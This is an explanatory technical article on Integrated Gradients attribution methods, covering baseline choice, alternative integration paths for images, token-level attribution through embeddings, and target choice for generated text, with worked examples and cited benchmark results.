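Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that the image classifier Inception V4 had labelled correctly. They removed the pixels with the largest attributions and measured how quickly the score for the correct class fell. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that baselines do better on this test when they resemble the method used to remove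 pixels.

In a second test, the researchers removed a square around the centre of mass of the attributions. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random noise. Objects usually lie near the middle of a photograph, so even random attributions tend to pick out the right area. The article reached no conclusion about which baseline is best, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it for the view that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images.

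Black remains the usual baseline in image studies. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) used it for all its path methods and called this standard practice. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters on 500 ImageNet photographs. Their DiffID score is better when restoring the top-ranked pixels to an empty image quickly raises the class score and deleting them from the original quickly lowers it. Guided IG and Spectral IG in the table are variants that follow a different path from the baseline to the input.

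| Method | Zero baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Changing the baseline from zero to a blurred copy of the input nearly doubled IG's score. The choice of baseline also changed the order of the methods. IG was far behind Guided IG with the zero baseline but ahead of it with the blurred copy, and Guided IG was ahead of Spectral IG with the average colour as the baseline. A comparison that uses only one baseline may therefore measure how well each method suits that baseline.

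The test also needs a replacement value for deleted pixels, and Picard and colleagues prove that this choice can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. If the test sets pixels to zero, IG and gradient times input both rank the pixels optimally. If it adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient is best. None of the replacement values they tried both removed the information in an image and kept the image similar to the training data.

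Geiger and colleagues ran deletion tests but did not treat them as a measure of faithfulness for medical images. They mainly compared the attributions with regions annotated as diseased. The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside these regions, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
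| All ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training examples, averaged attributions | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Average of healthy examples | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Generated healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Generated healthy version, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A different conventional baseline did best on each dataset. The baselines in the last two rows are healthy versions of the patient's own image, produced by a generative model. Geiger and colleagues require such a baseline to have a near-neutral score, look like a plausible medical image and stay close to the input. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the possible error in the attributions grows in proportion to the baseline's distance from a perfect healthy version. The main drawback is the computation needed to generate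 the images.

The better scores don't show that these attributions are more faithful to the classifier. IG can only give a nonzero attribution to pixels that the generator changed. If a classifier recognised sick patients by a label in the corner of the X-ray, and the generated healthy version kept the label, the label would get an attribution of zero. The attributions would still score well for overlap with the diseased region, and the user would miss the classifier's reliance on the label.

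One of Geiger and colleagues' own checks supports this concern. They kept only the attributions inside the annotated regions and deleted pixels in order of attribution, but the classifier's confidence did not fall quickly on any of the three datasets. They suggest that the classifier may use information from outside the regions, or that deletion produces images too unnatural to test. But the generator alone does not explain IG's results. Simply subtracting the healthy version from the input did worse than IG with the same baselines, putting between 87% and 97% of the total attribution outside the annotated regions.

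### When zero is a justified baseline

For some networks, the user can prove that zero represents an absence. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks that process molecules as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each network detects one chemical pattern, and the researchers set its weights by hand so they would know exactly how it works.

In these networks, the message from atom i to atom j is a product of three terms, which depend on the features of atom i, the features of atom j and the bond between them:

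mᵢⱼ = ReLU(xᵢᵀW_from) ⊙ ReLU(xⱼᵀW_to) ⊙ ReLU(eᵢⱼᵀW_e)

The sign ⊙ means the network multiplies the three lists of numbers entry by entry. If all of an atom's features are zero, every message to or from that atom has a factor of zero, so the message is zero too. Each atom then adds up its incoming messages and a constant called a bias, and applies a ReLU. None of the 14 networks has a positive bias, so an atom that receives no messages stays at zero. Setting an atom's features to zero therefore has the same effect as removing the atom.

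When every atom is zero, nothing in the network is active and the output is 0, which means "no pattern". It follows from the equations that this baseline meets both of the 2017 criteria. IG can still give credit to irrelevant atoms, because it uses the gradients at points along the path from the baseline to the input.

The argument depends on the design of these networks, because in a trained network with positive biases, an atom with all-zero features can still become active and affect its neighbours. The user should at least check the output at the baseline, although the microscope example shows that a low output alone doesn't prove the baseline is empty.

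### Reporting sensitivity to the baseline

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or if they present the result as the single correct attribution. A report should therefore name the baseline, give the network's output at it, and explain what comparison the baseline represents. For images, it should also say whether "zero" means zero before or after preprocessing.

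It should then give results for at least one other reasonable baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does this for a network that detects depression from electrical recordings of the brain. The study ran IG on 4,000 correctly detected samples, once with a baseline of zero and once with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the training data. Zero represents no signal, while the noise keeps a recording's general statistics but disrupts its patterns over time.

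The range of each attribution across baselines is more informative than its average. In the symptom example, the attribution to x₁ ranges from 0.603 to 0.684 across the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 1), while the attribution to x₂ ranges from 0 to 0.302. The first symptom therefore contributed more with either baseline. The second symptom's attribution varies more, so any figure for it should be reported with its baseline.

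A report of Expected Gradients results also needs to state the source of the baselines and the number of samples. Repeating the calculation with new random draws from the same source shows how much of the variation in the attributions comes from sampling.

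## Other paths from the baseline to the input

The straight line passes through uniformly dimmed copies of the photograph if the baseline is black, or mixtures of the photograph and static if the baseline is noise. Few training images look like either, so training does little to control the gradients there. IG adds up those gradients, and its image maps often show speckle, meaning scattered pixels with large attributions far from the object.

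Two pixels are enough to show the problem. Suppose every pixel in the training data is either black (0) or white (1), and a network computes

F = x₁ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

The second term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so the output for every image of this kind is x₁. But the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through greys, where the second term is nonzero, so IG gives x₁ an attribution of 0 and x₂ an attribution of 1. A path that raises x₂ to 1 before changing x₁ gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0, which matches how the network treats real images.

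*Guided Integrated Gradients* examined a trained network to find the source of the speckle. For one photograph, the output barely changed between α = 0.3 and α = 1, yet the gradient stayed large. Most of it was perpendicular to the straight path. At each point on the path, the contributions from this perpendicular part add up to zero across all the pixels, but a single pixel's contribution can still be large. Each pixel's contributions would cancel along the path if the gradients pointed in random directions. In the examples the paper examined, gradients at different points were correlated, so the contributions accumulated.

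### Sharpening a blurred copy

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replaced dimming with blurring. Their method, Blur IG, starts from a copy of the image so blurred that it should contain no information, and sharpens it until it becomes the original. If L(α) is the image after a Gaussian blur of strength α, the attribution of pixel i is

BlurIGᵢ = ∫ (∂F(L(α))/∂Lᵢ) × (dLᵢ/dα) dα, with α going from a very large value down to 0

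The rate dLᵢ/dα depends on how much the pixel differs from its neighbours, so each step multiplies the gradient by the output of an edge detector. The blur strength at which most of the attribution accumulates also indicates the scale at which the network recognises an object. For a steel arch bridge, this happened while the image was still fairly blurred. For a Maltese dog, it happened in the last stage of sharpening, when fine detail appears.

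Xu and colleagues chose Gaussian blur because it removes structure from an image without creating new bright or dark spots, whereas mixing an image with noise creates them. To check that the intermediate images were more natural, they recorded the last wrong label the network gave before settling on the right one. With Blur IG, the average distance between this label and the correct one in a hierarchy of object names was 8.59, compared with 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline.

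Blur IG computes as many gradients as IG for the same number of steps, and can process them in parallel because the path is known in advance. But Singhi and Kumari (2024) observed in *Strengthening Interpretability* that the image hardly changes until roughly the last 10% of the steps, so many of the steps add little.

Blur IG's measured gains were modest. One common score, the AUC, is the chance that a random pixel inside a human-annotated region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur IG scored 0.738, compared with 0.710 for IG with a black baseline and 0.729 for IG averaged over black and white baselines. On 141 retina images, Blur IG scored 0.831, compared with 0.828 for IG with a black baseline.

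### Moving the smallest gradients first

Guided IG lets the network choose the path. It starts at the baseline and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest gradients, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values.
4. Credit each one with its gradient times the distance it moved.

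In the two-pixel example, the gradient for x₂ is zero at the baseline, so x₂ moves first and Guided IG gives the attributions 1 and 0.

The method has to run one step at a time, and its path can also stray far from the straight line. To limit the straying, the user can add anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through.

On ImageNet with an Inception network, Guided IG had an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.655 for IG. On 165 retina images, it scored 0.619 without anchors, below both IG (0.833) and a simple edge detector (0.643). With 20 anchors, it reached 0.863. The number of anchors is therefore another setting to choose, and the best number was different for photographs and retina images.

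Singhi and Kumari found that Guided IG's maps looked starkly different on a GPU than on a CPU. A plausible reason is that tiny rounding differences change which pixels fall in the lowest 10%, and each choice affects all later ones.

### Reweighting each step

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep the path and change how each step divides the credit. IG multiplies each feature's gradient gᵢ by the distance the feature moved. IDGI takes the change in output over the step, d, and divides it in proportion to the squared gradients:

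share of feature i = d × gᵢ² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²)

Yang and colleagues argue that each step has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, and that only the first part changes the output. They therefore discard the second part as noise.

The discarded part also contains information about how far each feature moved. For F = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ at the input (1, 10), with a baseline of zero, the features contribute 3 and 5, but IDGI gives them 7.78 and 0.22. Every path method gives 3 and 5 for this function, so IDGI is not a path method, even though it follows a path. It can also lose the sign of an attribution. For σ(4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1), where IG gave 0.924 and −0.462, IDGI gives 0.370 and 0.092, so it counts evidence against the class as evidence for it.

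Yang and colleagues state that IDGI satisfies all the 2017 axioms except Linearity, though it satisfies Sensitivity (a) only if the output rises or falls steadily along the path. Completeness holds for any number of steps, because the changes in output at each step always add up to the total change. The completeness check therefore can't reveal that the user has taken too few steps.

IDGI needs more steps than IG. Singhi and Kumari measured the insertion score, which is higher when adding the top-ranked pixels to a blank image quickly restores the class probability. For DenseNet169, going from 32 to 128 steps raised IG's score from 0.125 to 0.130 and IDGI's from 0.268 to 0.388.

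In the original tests, IDGI improved the insertion scores of IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on all eleven ImageNet classifiers. Singhi and Kumari repeated the test on ten classifiers and found an improvement in 27 of 30 cases. The three exceptions all involved Blur IG, and the score never fell by more than 0.007. They also found that IDGI's maps changed much less when they compressed the photographs as JPEGs. But they measured the change by squared error, which is smaller for methods with smaller attributions unless the maps are first put on the same scale.

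### From coarse to fine

Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, also begins with broad structure, but it doesn't blur the image. It takes the difference between the input and the baseline, one colour channel at a time, and breaks it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, with a size σₖ. The path adds the largest patterns first:

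γ(α) = x′ + Σₖ φₖ(α) σₖ uₖvₖᵀ

Here uₖ and vₖ are the column and row, and φₖ rises from 0 to 1, starting earlier for larger patterns. An overlap setting controls how many patterns grow at once. At its maximum of 1, all patterns grow together and the method becomes ordinary IG.

The decomposition added about 16% to the running time, from 1.05 to 1.21 seconds per image. The table gives ImageNet results for DiffID, the score from the comparison of baselines. Higher scores are better.

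| Network | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.347 | 0.378 |

Part of this gap comes from the baseline. Blur IG started from a blurred image and the other three from a black one. In the earlier comparison of baselines on ResNet18, IG scored within about 0.01 of Spectral IG when both used a blurred baseline.

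The score also depends on the overlap setting. On ResNet18, it stayed at about 0.34 for overlaps from 0.3 to 0.5 but fell to 0.230 at 0.6. The ordering works better on images than on text, where Spectral IG with its default overlap did worse than IG in three of four tests.

### Finding backdoor triggers

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the network works normally until a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the image and changes the label. An attribution map of a triggered image should highlight the trigger. Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *Xplain*, presented a revised form of IG for this purpose at the USENIX Security conference. (Kavita Kumari, the first author, is not the Kumari of the IDGI study.)

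Xplain evaluates the gradient at the points

p(α) = x′ + α(x′ + α(x − x′ + x̃))

where x̃ is a copy of the input with speckle noise, made by adding to each pixel a random multiple of its own value. The noise is meant to keep the gradients from saturating and to break up correlations between pixels. The second x′ is meant to preserve the influence of the baseline. As in IG, the method then averages the gradients and multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

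With a black baseline, the second x′ is zero. The formula also adds the input twice, once as x and once inside x̃, so the path ends at an image about twice as bright as the original. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that completeness needs adjusting, and say the attributions add up to F(p) − F(x′). The adjusted rule still fails for F(x) = x with a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and no noise. The path ends at 2, so the attributions should total 2, but the average gradient and the attribution are both 1.

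Xplain nevertheless scored well on clean ImageNet images. Scores are percentages, and a good method scores high on insertion and low on deletion.

| Network | Insertion: IG | Insertion: Guided IG | Insertion: Xplain | Deletion: IG | Deletion: Guided IG | Deletion: Xplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 19.7 | 17.2 | 27.6 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| ResNet101 | 16.1 | 14.0 | 24.2 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
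| ResNet152 | 31.6 | 42.8 | 55.9 | 23.4 | 11.5 | 10.7 |

For the backdoor tests, Kumari and colleagues used triggers such as crosses and stars that covered 0.45% or 0.9% of the image. With one trigger, IG highlighted it but de-emphasized the rest of the image. With two, IG tended to highlight only the cross, while Xplain highlighted both.

They also trained networks with decoys, patterns that a network learns to detect but that don't change the label. In one network, the small decoy caused the attacker's label in 0.02% of images and the true trigger in 98.35%. In another, either of two small patterns alone caused the attacker's label in 2% to 3% of images, and both together in 98.94%. According to the paper, the other methods gave the decoys too much weight and Xplain did not.

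Those percentages measure how well the backdoors worked, not how often Xplain found them. The only evidence that Xplain finds triggers is a set of example maps, with no detection rate or count of false alarms on clean images.

### Whether the axioms still justify the result

| Method | What determines the path | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry-Preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Input and baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
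| Blur IG | Input | Yes, relative to the blurred copy | Yes | No |
| Guided IG | Input, baseline and network | Yes | No | Yes |
| IDGI on the straight line | Input and baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spectral IG | Input and baseline | Yes | Yes | Only for rotations and reflections of the whole image |

Guided IG violates Linearity because its path depends on the network. Let F = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁, with both features going from 0 to 1. At the baseline, x₂ has the smaller gradient and moves first, so the attributions are 1.1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If we add 0.2x₂ to F, Linearity requires x₂'s attribution to rise to 0.2 and x₁'s to stay at 1.1. But x₁ now has the smaller gradient and moves first, so the attributions become 0.1 and 1.2. The small added term has shifted all the credit for the product x₁x₂ from x₁ to x₂. Someone comparing two versions of a network with Guided IG therefore can't easily tell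 whether the network uses its features differently or only the path changed.

Blur IG and Spectral IG keep Linearity, since their paths don't depend on the network, but they can move a pixel one way and then back. For example, an image might have three white pixels and one black pixel, with a black baseline. If Spectral IG adds its patterns strictly one at a time, the first pattern brings the white pixels to 1.17, 0.72 and 0.72 and the black one to 0.45. The black pixel has the same value in the baseline and the input, yet it can receive an attribution because it turns grey along the path. The theorem that Lundstrom and colleagues repaired covers only paths on which each feature moves in one direction, so it doesn't support either method.

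Guided IG and Blur IG also violate affine scale invariance, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn used to single out IG among path methods. Changing a feature's units changes the size of its gradient, and so its place in the order in which Guided IG changes features. In Blur IG, rescaling one pixel changes the paths of its neighbours.

Xu and colleagues reply that the symmetry axiom does not suit images, because it treats two pixels as interchangeable whatever their positions, whereas the information in an image lies in edges and textures. *Guided Integrated Gradients* points out that IG preserves symmetry for every possible function, but a user is explaining one given network, and other paths may also preserve symmetry for that network.

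Both replies are reasonable, but they weaken the case for these methods as well as the case for IG. Every path satisfies completeness and Sensitivity (b), and it also satisfies Implementation Invariance if it depends only on the function and the inputs, so these axioms give no reason to prefer one path over another. Further theorems support the straight line for readers who accept their premises, while the case for the other paths has to rest on measurements.

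### Whether a cleaner map is a truer one

The best argument for the cleaner maps is that the speckle can come from inputs the network will never receive, as in the two-pixel example. There is some evidence of this in trained networks. When a network correctly classified a carton as "eggnog", IG highlighted the top of the container and Blur IG highlighted the printed label. Xu and colleagues found that the network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", so the label seemed to matter.

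But a map can look clean without reflecting the network at all. On 5,000 photographs from the Open Images collection, the edge detector, which does not use the network, scored an AUC of 0.606 for finding the annotated object. IG scored 0.557, and Guided IG scored 0.630, only slightly better than the edge detector. Another test revealed the highlighted regions to the network and measured its confidence. On that test, IG scored 0.694, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.634, and the edge detector scored 0.537.

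Guided IG's definition of noise also partly determines the attributions it produces. The ideal path minimises the total size of the contributions along it, ignoring their signs. When the output rises from the baseline to the input, this total is smallest if no feature lowers the output along the way. The definition therefore favours paths on which evidence against the class disappears, even though some of that evidence may be real.

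The same preference affects one of the paper's tests, which followed paths from an image through two other points and back. If the true attribution is the average over all possible paths, every pixel's total attribution should be zero, because each path cancels with its reverse. A method that produces smaller contributions therefore has an advantage, whether or not they are correct. Guided IG's mean squared error was 19%, 24% and 28% of IG's on the three networks tested.

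Kim and colleagues say that the mathematical optimality of their path doesn't imply that its attributions are faithful. XRAI, which averages IG's attributions over image segments, matched annotated objects much better than Blur IG, with an AUC of 0.836, but Xu and colleagues say it did so by trading faithfulness for visual coherence. They also found that each path has its own bias. For a photograph of a baboon, IG with a greyscale baseline emphasised the pink face, while Blur IG emphasised the outline of the head and limbs. If the network uses both colour and shape, neither map is complete.

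## Attributing to words through their embeddings

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. IG can't use these numbers as features because they are only labels, so the output has no slope between one and the next. If "good" is token 500 and "bad" is token 900, the point halfway between them is token 700, which could be an unrelated word such as "Tuesday".

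The model then looks up each number in a table to get the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. Every later operation has a gradient, so the coordinates of the embeddings can serve as features. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Captum library takes gradients at the output of the lookup and combines them into one score per token.

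### From coordinates to one score per token

The calculation has four steps:

1. Look up the embedding of every token in the text and in the baseline.
2. Move all the embeddings together along the straight line from the baseline to the text.
3. Compute the IG attribution of every coordinate of every token.
4. Add up each token's coordinates.

If eₜⱼ is coordinate j of token t's embedding and e′ₜⱼ is its baseline value, the token's score is

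score of token t = Σⱼ (eₜⱼ − e′ₜⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂eₜⱼ dα

where the gradient is evaluated along the line. The token scores are subtotals of the coordinate attributions, so they still add up to F(x) − F(x′). A word that the model splits into several tokens gets the sum of their scores.

A toy classifier estimates the probability that a review is positive. Its input is two tokens, "great" with the embedding (2, 1) and "film" with (4, −3). It adds up all four coordinates to get z, and its output is F = σ(z − 1). With a baseline of zeros, z rises from 0 to 4 and F from 0.269 to 0.953, an increase of 0.684. The coordinates all have a weight of 1, so IG divides the increase among them in proportion to their values.

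| Token | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Signed sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.342 | 0.171 | 0.513 | 0.382 |
| film | 0.684 | −0.513 | 0.171 | 0.855 |

Some software uses the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, in place of the signed sum. The signed sum ranks "great" first, whereas the norm ranks "film" first. Replacing "great" with zeros lowers F by 0.453, and replacing "film" lowers it by only 0.072, so the signed sum's order is correct.

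The norm also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose we store the sum and the difference of each token's two numbers instead, so "great" becomes (3, 1) and "film" becomes (1, 7), and have the classifier add up only the first coordinates. Its output for each text stays the same, and so does each word's signed sum. But the attributions are now (0.513, 0) for "great" and (0.171, 0) for "film", so the norm ranks "great" first.

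The individual coordinates of a trained embedding seldom have meaning, so attributions with opposite signs within one token usually don't indicate conflicting evidence. A token whose attributions sum to nearly zero can still affect the output by raising it on one part of the line and lowering it on another.

### Zero, padding and mask baselines

The all-zero vector matches no token in the vocabulary, but Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it as the baseline because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. They offer this as an explanation of why the zero vector worked for them, but report no measurements to support it.

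Many researchers use the embedding of the padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length, as the baseline. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that this embedding is untrained, so it could lie close to some words and far from others. Enguehard writes the padding embedding as a vector of zeros, so the objection applies to the zero baseline too.

Enguehard prefers the mask token as the baseline. BERT and similar models are trained to predict the words that this token replaces in a text, so they have already processed its embedding many times, and ideally it is no closer to one word than to another. Enguehard concedes that using a trained token seems to go against the idea of an uninformative baseline.

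The choice of baseline made a large difference for ordinary IG. Enguehard deleted the 20% of words with the highest attributions from IMDB film reviews and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the drop was 0.186 with the padding baseline and 0.534 with the mask baseline. For RoBERTa, it was 0.169 with padding and 0.441 with the mask.

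Most models that generate text have no mask token. Enguehard suggests using padding for them, but recent work often uses the end-of-sequence token (EOS), which marks where a text stops. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the EOS embedding as the IG baseline. This embedding has the advantage of being trained, but EOS also has a meaning, so a prompt made of end markers may not be neutral.

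### Positions and special tokens

BERT and GPT-2 encode word order by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. If the baseline sets the combined vector to zero, the token's score mixes the effects of the word and its position in the sentence. To attribute only to the word, one can interpolate the word embedding and add the same position vector at every point on the line, so that the position vectors cancel in x − x′. Llama models don't need this step because they encode position inside the attention layers rather than in the embeddings.

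The baseline should usually keep special tokens, such as the markers at the start and end of a text, unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a translation system, setting every embedding to zero except those of the two markers. The markers then get a score of zero, and the other tokens' scores add up to the whole change in output. In the same way, a user can study one document in a long prompt by keeping the instructions unchanged in the baseline.

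*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves punctuation and formatting marks out of its attributions to reduce noise. If the software computes scores for these tokens and then discards them, the remaining scores no longer add up to the change in output. Keeping the tokens the same in the baseline as in the input avoids this, but the change is then measured from a different baseline.

### A question classifier and a translation system

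In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues used a zero baseline to study a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Engineers often write such classifiers by hand as lists of trigger phrases, and the researchers wanted to see whether they could use a trained network to find new phrases.

The attributions mostly agreed with familiar rules. For example, "how many" received a large share of the score for a numeric answer. "Total number" also emerged as a cue for numeric questions, which an engineer could add to the list. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", however, "charles" received a positive attribution for a yes-or-no answer. A name doesn't affect what type of answer a question needs, so this looks like an accident of the training data. The paper lists only a few example questions, so it doesn't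 establish how often the network relied on either cue.

For the translation system, the researchers attributed the probability of each output token to the input tokens. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, "und" was attributed mostly to "and", and "Morgen" mostly to "morning". The result is an alignment between the two sentences.

The system also had attention weights, which are often read as an alignment. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attention gives an incomplete picture, because an input word can also influence the output through the network's memory cell and recurrent state. The gradient covers all these routes. Their only test of the alignments was whether they made intuitive sense.

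### Staying close to real words

BERT's embedding table contains about 30,000 points, one for each token, in a 768-dimensional space that is otherwise almost entirely empty. A straight line from the baseline, which is either another token's embedding or zero, to the embedding of "good" normally passes through no other token's embedding. The network never received these intermediate vectors in training, and dimmed photographs pose the same problem for image classifiers.

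Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measure the problem by the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest real word. Their method, Discretized IG, reduces this distance by building the path backwards from the word to the baseline:

1. Among the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table, choose an anchor word.
2. Keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the word's value and the baseline's. Replace any other coordinate with the word's own value, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline.
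3. Add the corrected vector to the path, then repeat the search from the anchor.

Suppose the word "film" is at (4, −3), the baseline is zero, m is 10 and the anchor is (3, 1). The anchor's first coordinate, 3, is between 0 and 4, so it stays. The second, 1, is not between −3 and 0, so it becomes −2.7, and the path goes through (3, −2.7). One version of the method uses the anchor that needs the smallest correction, and another uses the one with the most coordinates already in range.

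Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three datasets of film reviews or sentences from them. With a padding baseline, Discretized IG did better than IG and three other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. People shown highlighted sentences also preferred Discretized IG's explanations to IG's, though they could judge only whether the highlights looked sensible.

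Much of the improvement did not require choosing anchors carefully. One measure is the change in the log-probability of the predicted class after padding replaces the top 20% of words, where lower is better. For DistilBERT on IMDB, it was −0.446 for IG, −0.878 for the best version of Discretized IG, and −0.834 with anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

The method also complicates the completeness check. Asking for more points makes the path longer instead of filling it in, which increased the error. Sanyal and Ren solved this by inserting midpoints between neighbouring points, and three rounds of this reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%.

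### Changing one word at a time

Enguehard also pointed out that IG moves every word at once, so even if each interpolated embedding matched a real word, together they could form a sentence with a different meaning from the original. Sequential IG keeps the rest of the sentence fixed and moves one word's embedding from that of the mask token to its actual value, then does the same for the next word.

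The table compares the methods on the labelled sentences of SST-2. Each figure is the average drop in probability after deleting the 20% of words with the highest attributions, so higher is better.

| Model and baseline | IG | Discretized IG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, padding | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| DistilBERT, mask | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa, padding | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
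| RoBERTa, mask | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT, padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| BERT, mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

With the mask baseline, ordinary IG overtakes Discretized IG on all three models. Enguehard takes this as evidence that closeness to real words is not what matters. Sequential IG did best in every row, and its results hardly depended on the baseline for two of the models. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) returns to paths near real words and reports better scores than existing methods on almost all its measures for sentiment and question answering.

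Enguehard attributes the success of Sequential IG to intermediate sentences that keep their meaning. The method's own version of completeness suggests a simpler explanation. For each word, the attributions of the coordinates add up to

F(x) − F(x with that word masked)

This is the word's deletion effect. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their order. With enough points, Sequential IG therefore ranks words exactly as masking them one at a time would. That ranking suits a test that deletes words. Enguehard did not include plain masking in the comparison.

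Masking also takes far less compute. It needs one run of the network per word and no gradients, whereas Sequential IG computes a full integral for each word. Sequential IG took about five days on a single GPU to attribute BERT's outputs for 2,000 IMDB reviews.

Sequential IG also has the same weakness as deletion effects when the output saturates. If either "great" or "wonderful" alone is enough to produce the classifier's prediction, both words get a score near zero, while IG divides the credit between them. The integral still gives each coordinate's contribution, but few users need that for a word.

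### Scores for groups of words

A phrase such as "not funny" has a meaning that neither word has alone. Integrated Directional Gradients (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) is designed to score phrases as well as words. It groups features using a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases, the phrases into words, and so on down to single embedding coordinates.

For each group S, the method averages the slope of the output along the group's direction from baseline to input. It then takes the absolute value and divides it by the total of these values over all groups in the tree. The result is the group's "dividend", which is intended to measure what its members contribute together. A group's final score is its own dividend plus those of all the smaller groups inside it, so the whole sentence scores 1.

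A classifier correctly labelled "Frenetic but not really funny." as negative. The phrase "Frenetic but" scored 0.407, while "Frenetic" alone scored 0.269 and "but" 0.137, which add up to 0.406. The phrase "not really funny" scored 0.454, and the scores of its words add up to 0.453, so almost nothing in either phrase's score comes from the words acting together.

The formula doesn't isolate interactions in any case. Writing out the average slope gives

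average slope for S = (sum of the IG attributions in S) / (distance S moves)

It contains no information beyond ordinary IG. For F = x₁ + x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, the features don't interact. Each has an average slope of 1, and the pair has a slope of 2/√2, or about 1.41. The pair's dividend is therefore 41% of the total, when a measure of interaction should be zero.

Sikdar and colleagues gave up the Linearity axiom because normalised scores looked more intuitive, and they evaluated the method only on examples. They argue that deletion tests feed the network unfamiliar inputs, but their method has a similar problem because it computes gradients at the same interpolated embeddings as IG. For most purposes, adding up the signed IG scores of a phrase is simpler and keeps completeness. Neither approach shows how "not" changes the effect of "funny".

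### Choosing a target for generated text

A classifier has one obvious output to explain, but a generative model scores every token in its vocabulary at each step of its answer. The user has to reduce these scores to a single number F.

If one token matters most, such as the "Yes" in a yes-or-no answer, F can be that token's logit or log-probability. These can give different attributions, as they can in a classifier. Using the difference between two tokens' logits avoids this discrepancy, because it always equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

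For a whole answer y₁, …, y_L to a prompt x, the usual target is the log-probability of the sequence:

F(x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Captum used this target in 2023, and it remains standard in 2025 and 2026. The software feeds the model the finished answer and records the probability of each token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The answer stays the same at every point between the baseline and the prompt.

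A change in log-probability depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so an output token counts for more when its probability rises by a larger factor. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 at the baseline, and 0.9 and 0.5 with the real prompt. The log-probability rises by 2.20 for the first token and 0.22 for the second, so the first accounts for about 91% of the total being attributed. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 would count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, although a reader might care much less about it.

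A long answer also contains many tokens that have little to do with the user's question. If the user wants to know why the model chose one option over another, the difference between the log-probabilities of two complete answers is a better target. IG satisfies Linearity, so the user can compute IG for each answer separately and subtract the attributions.

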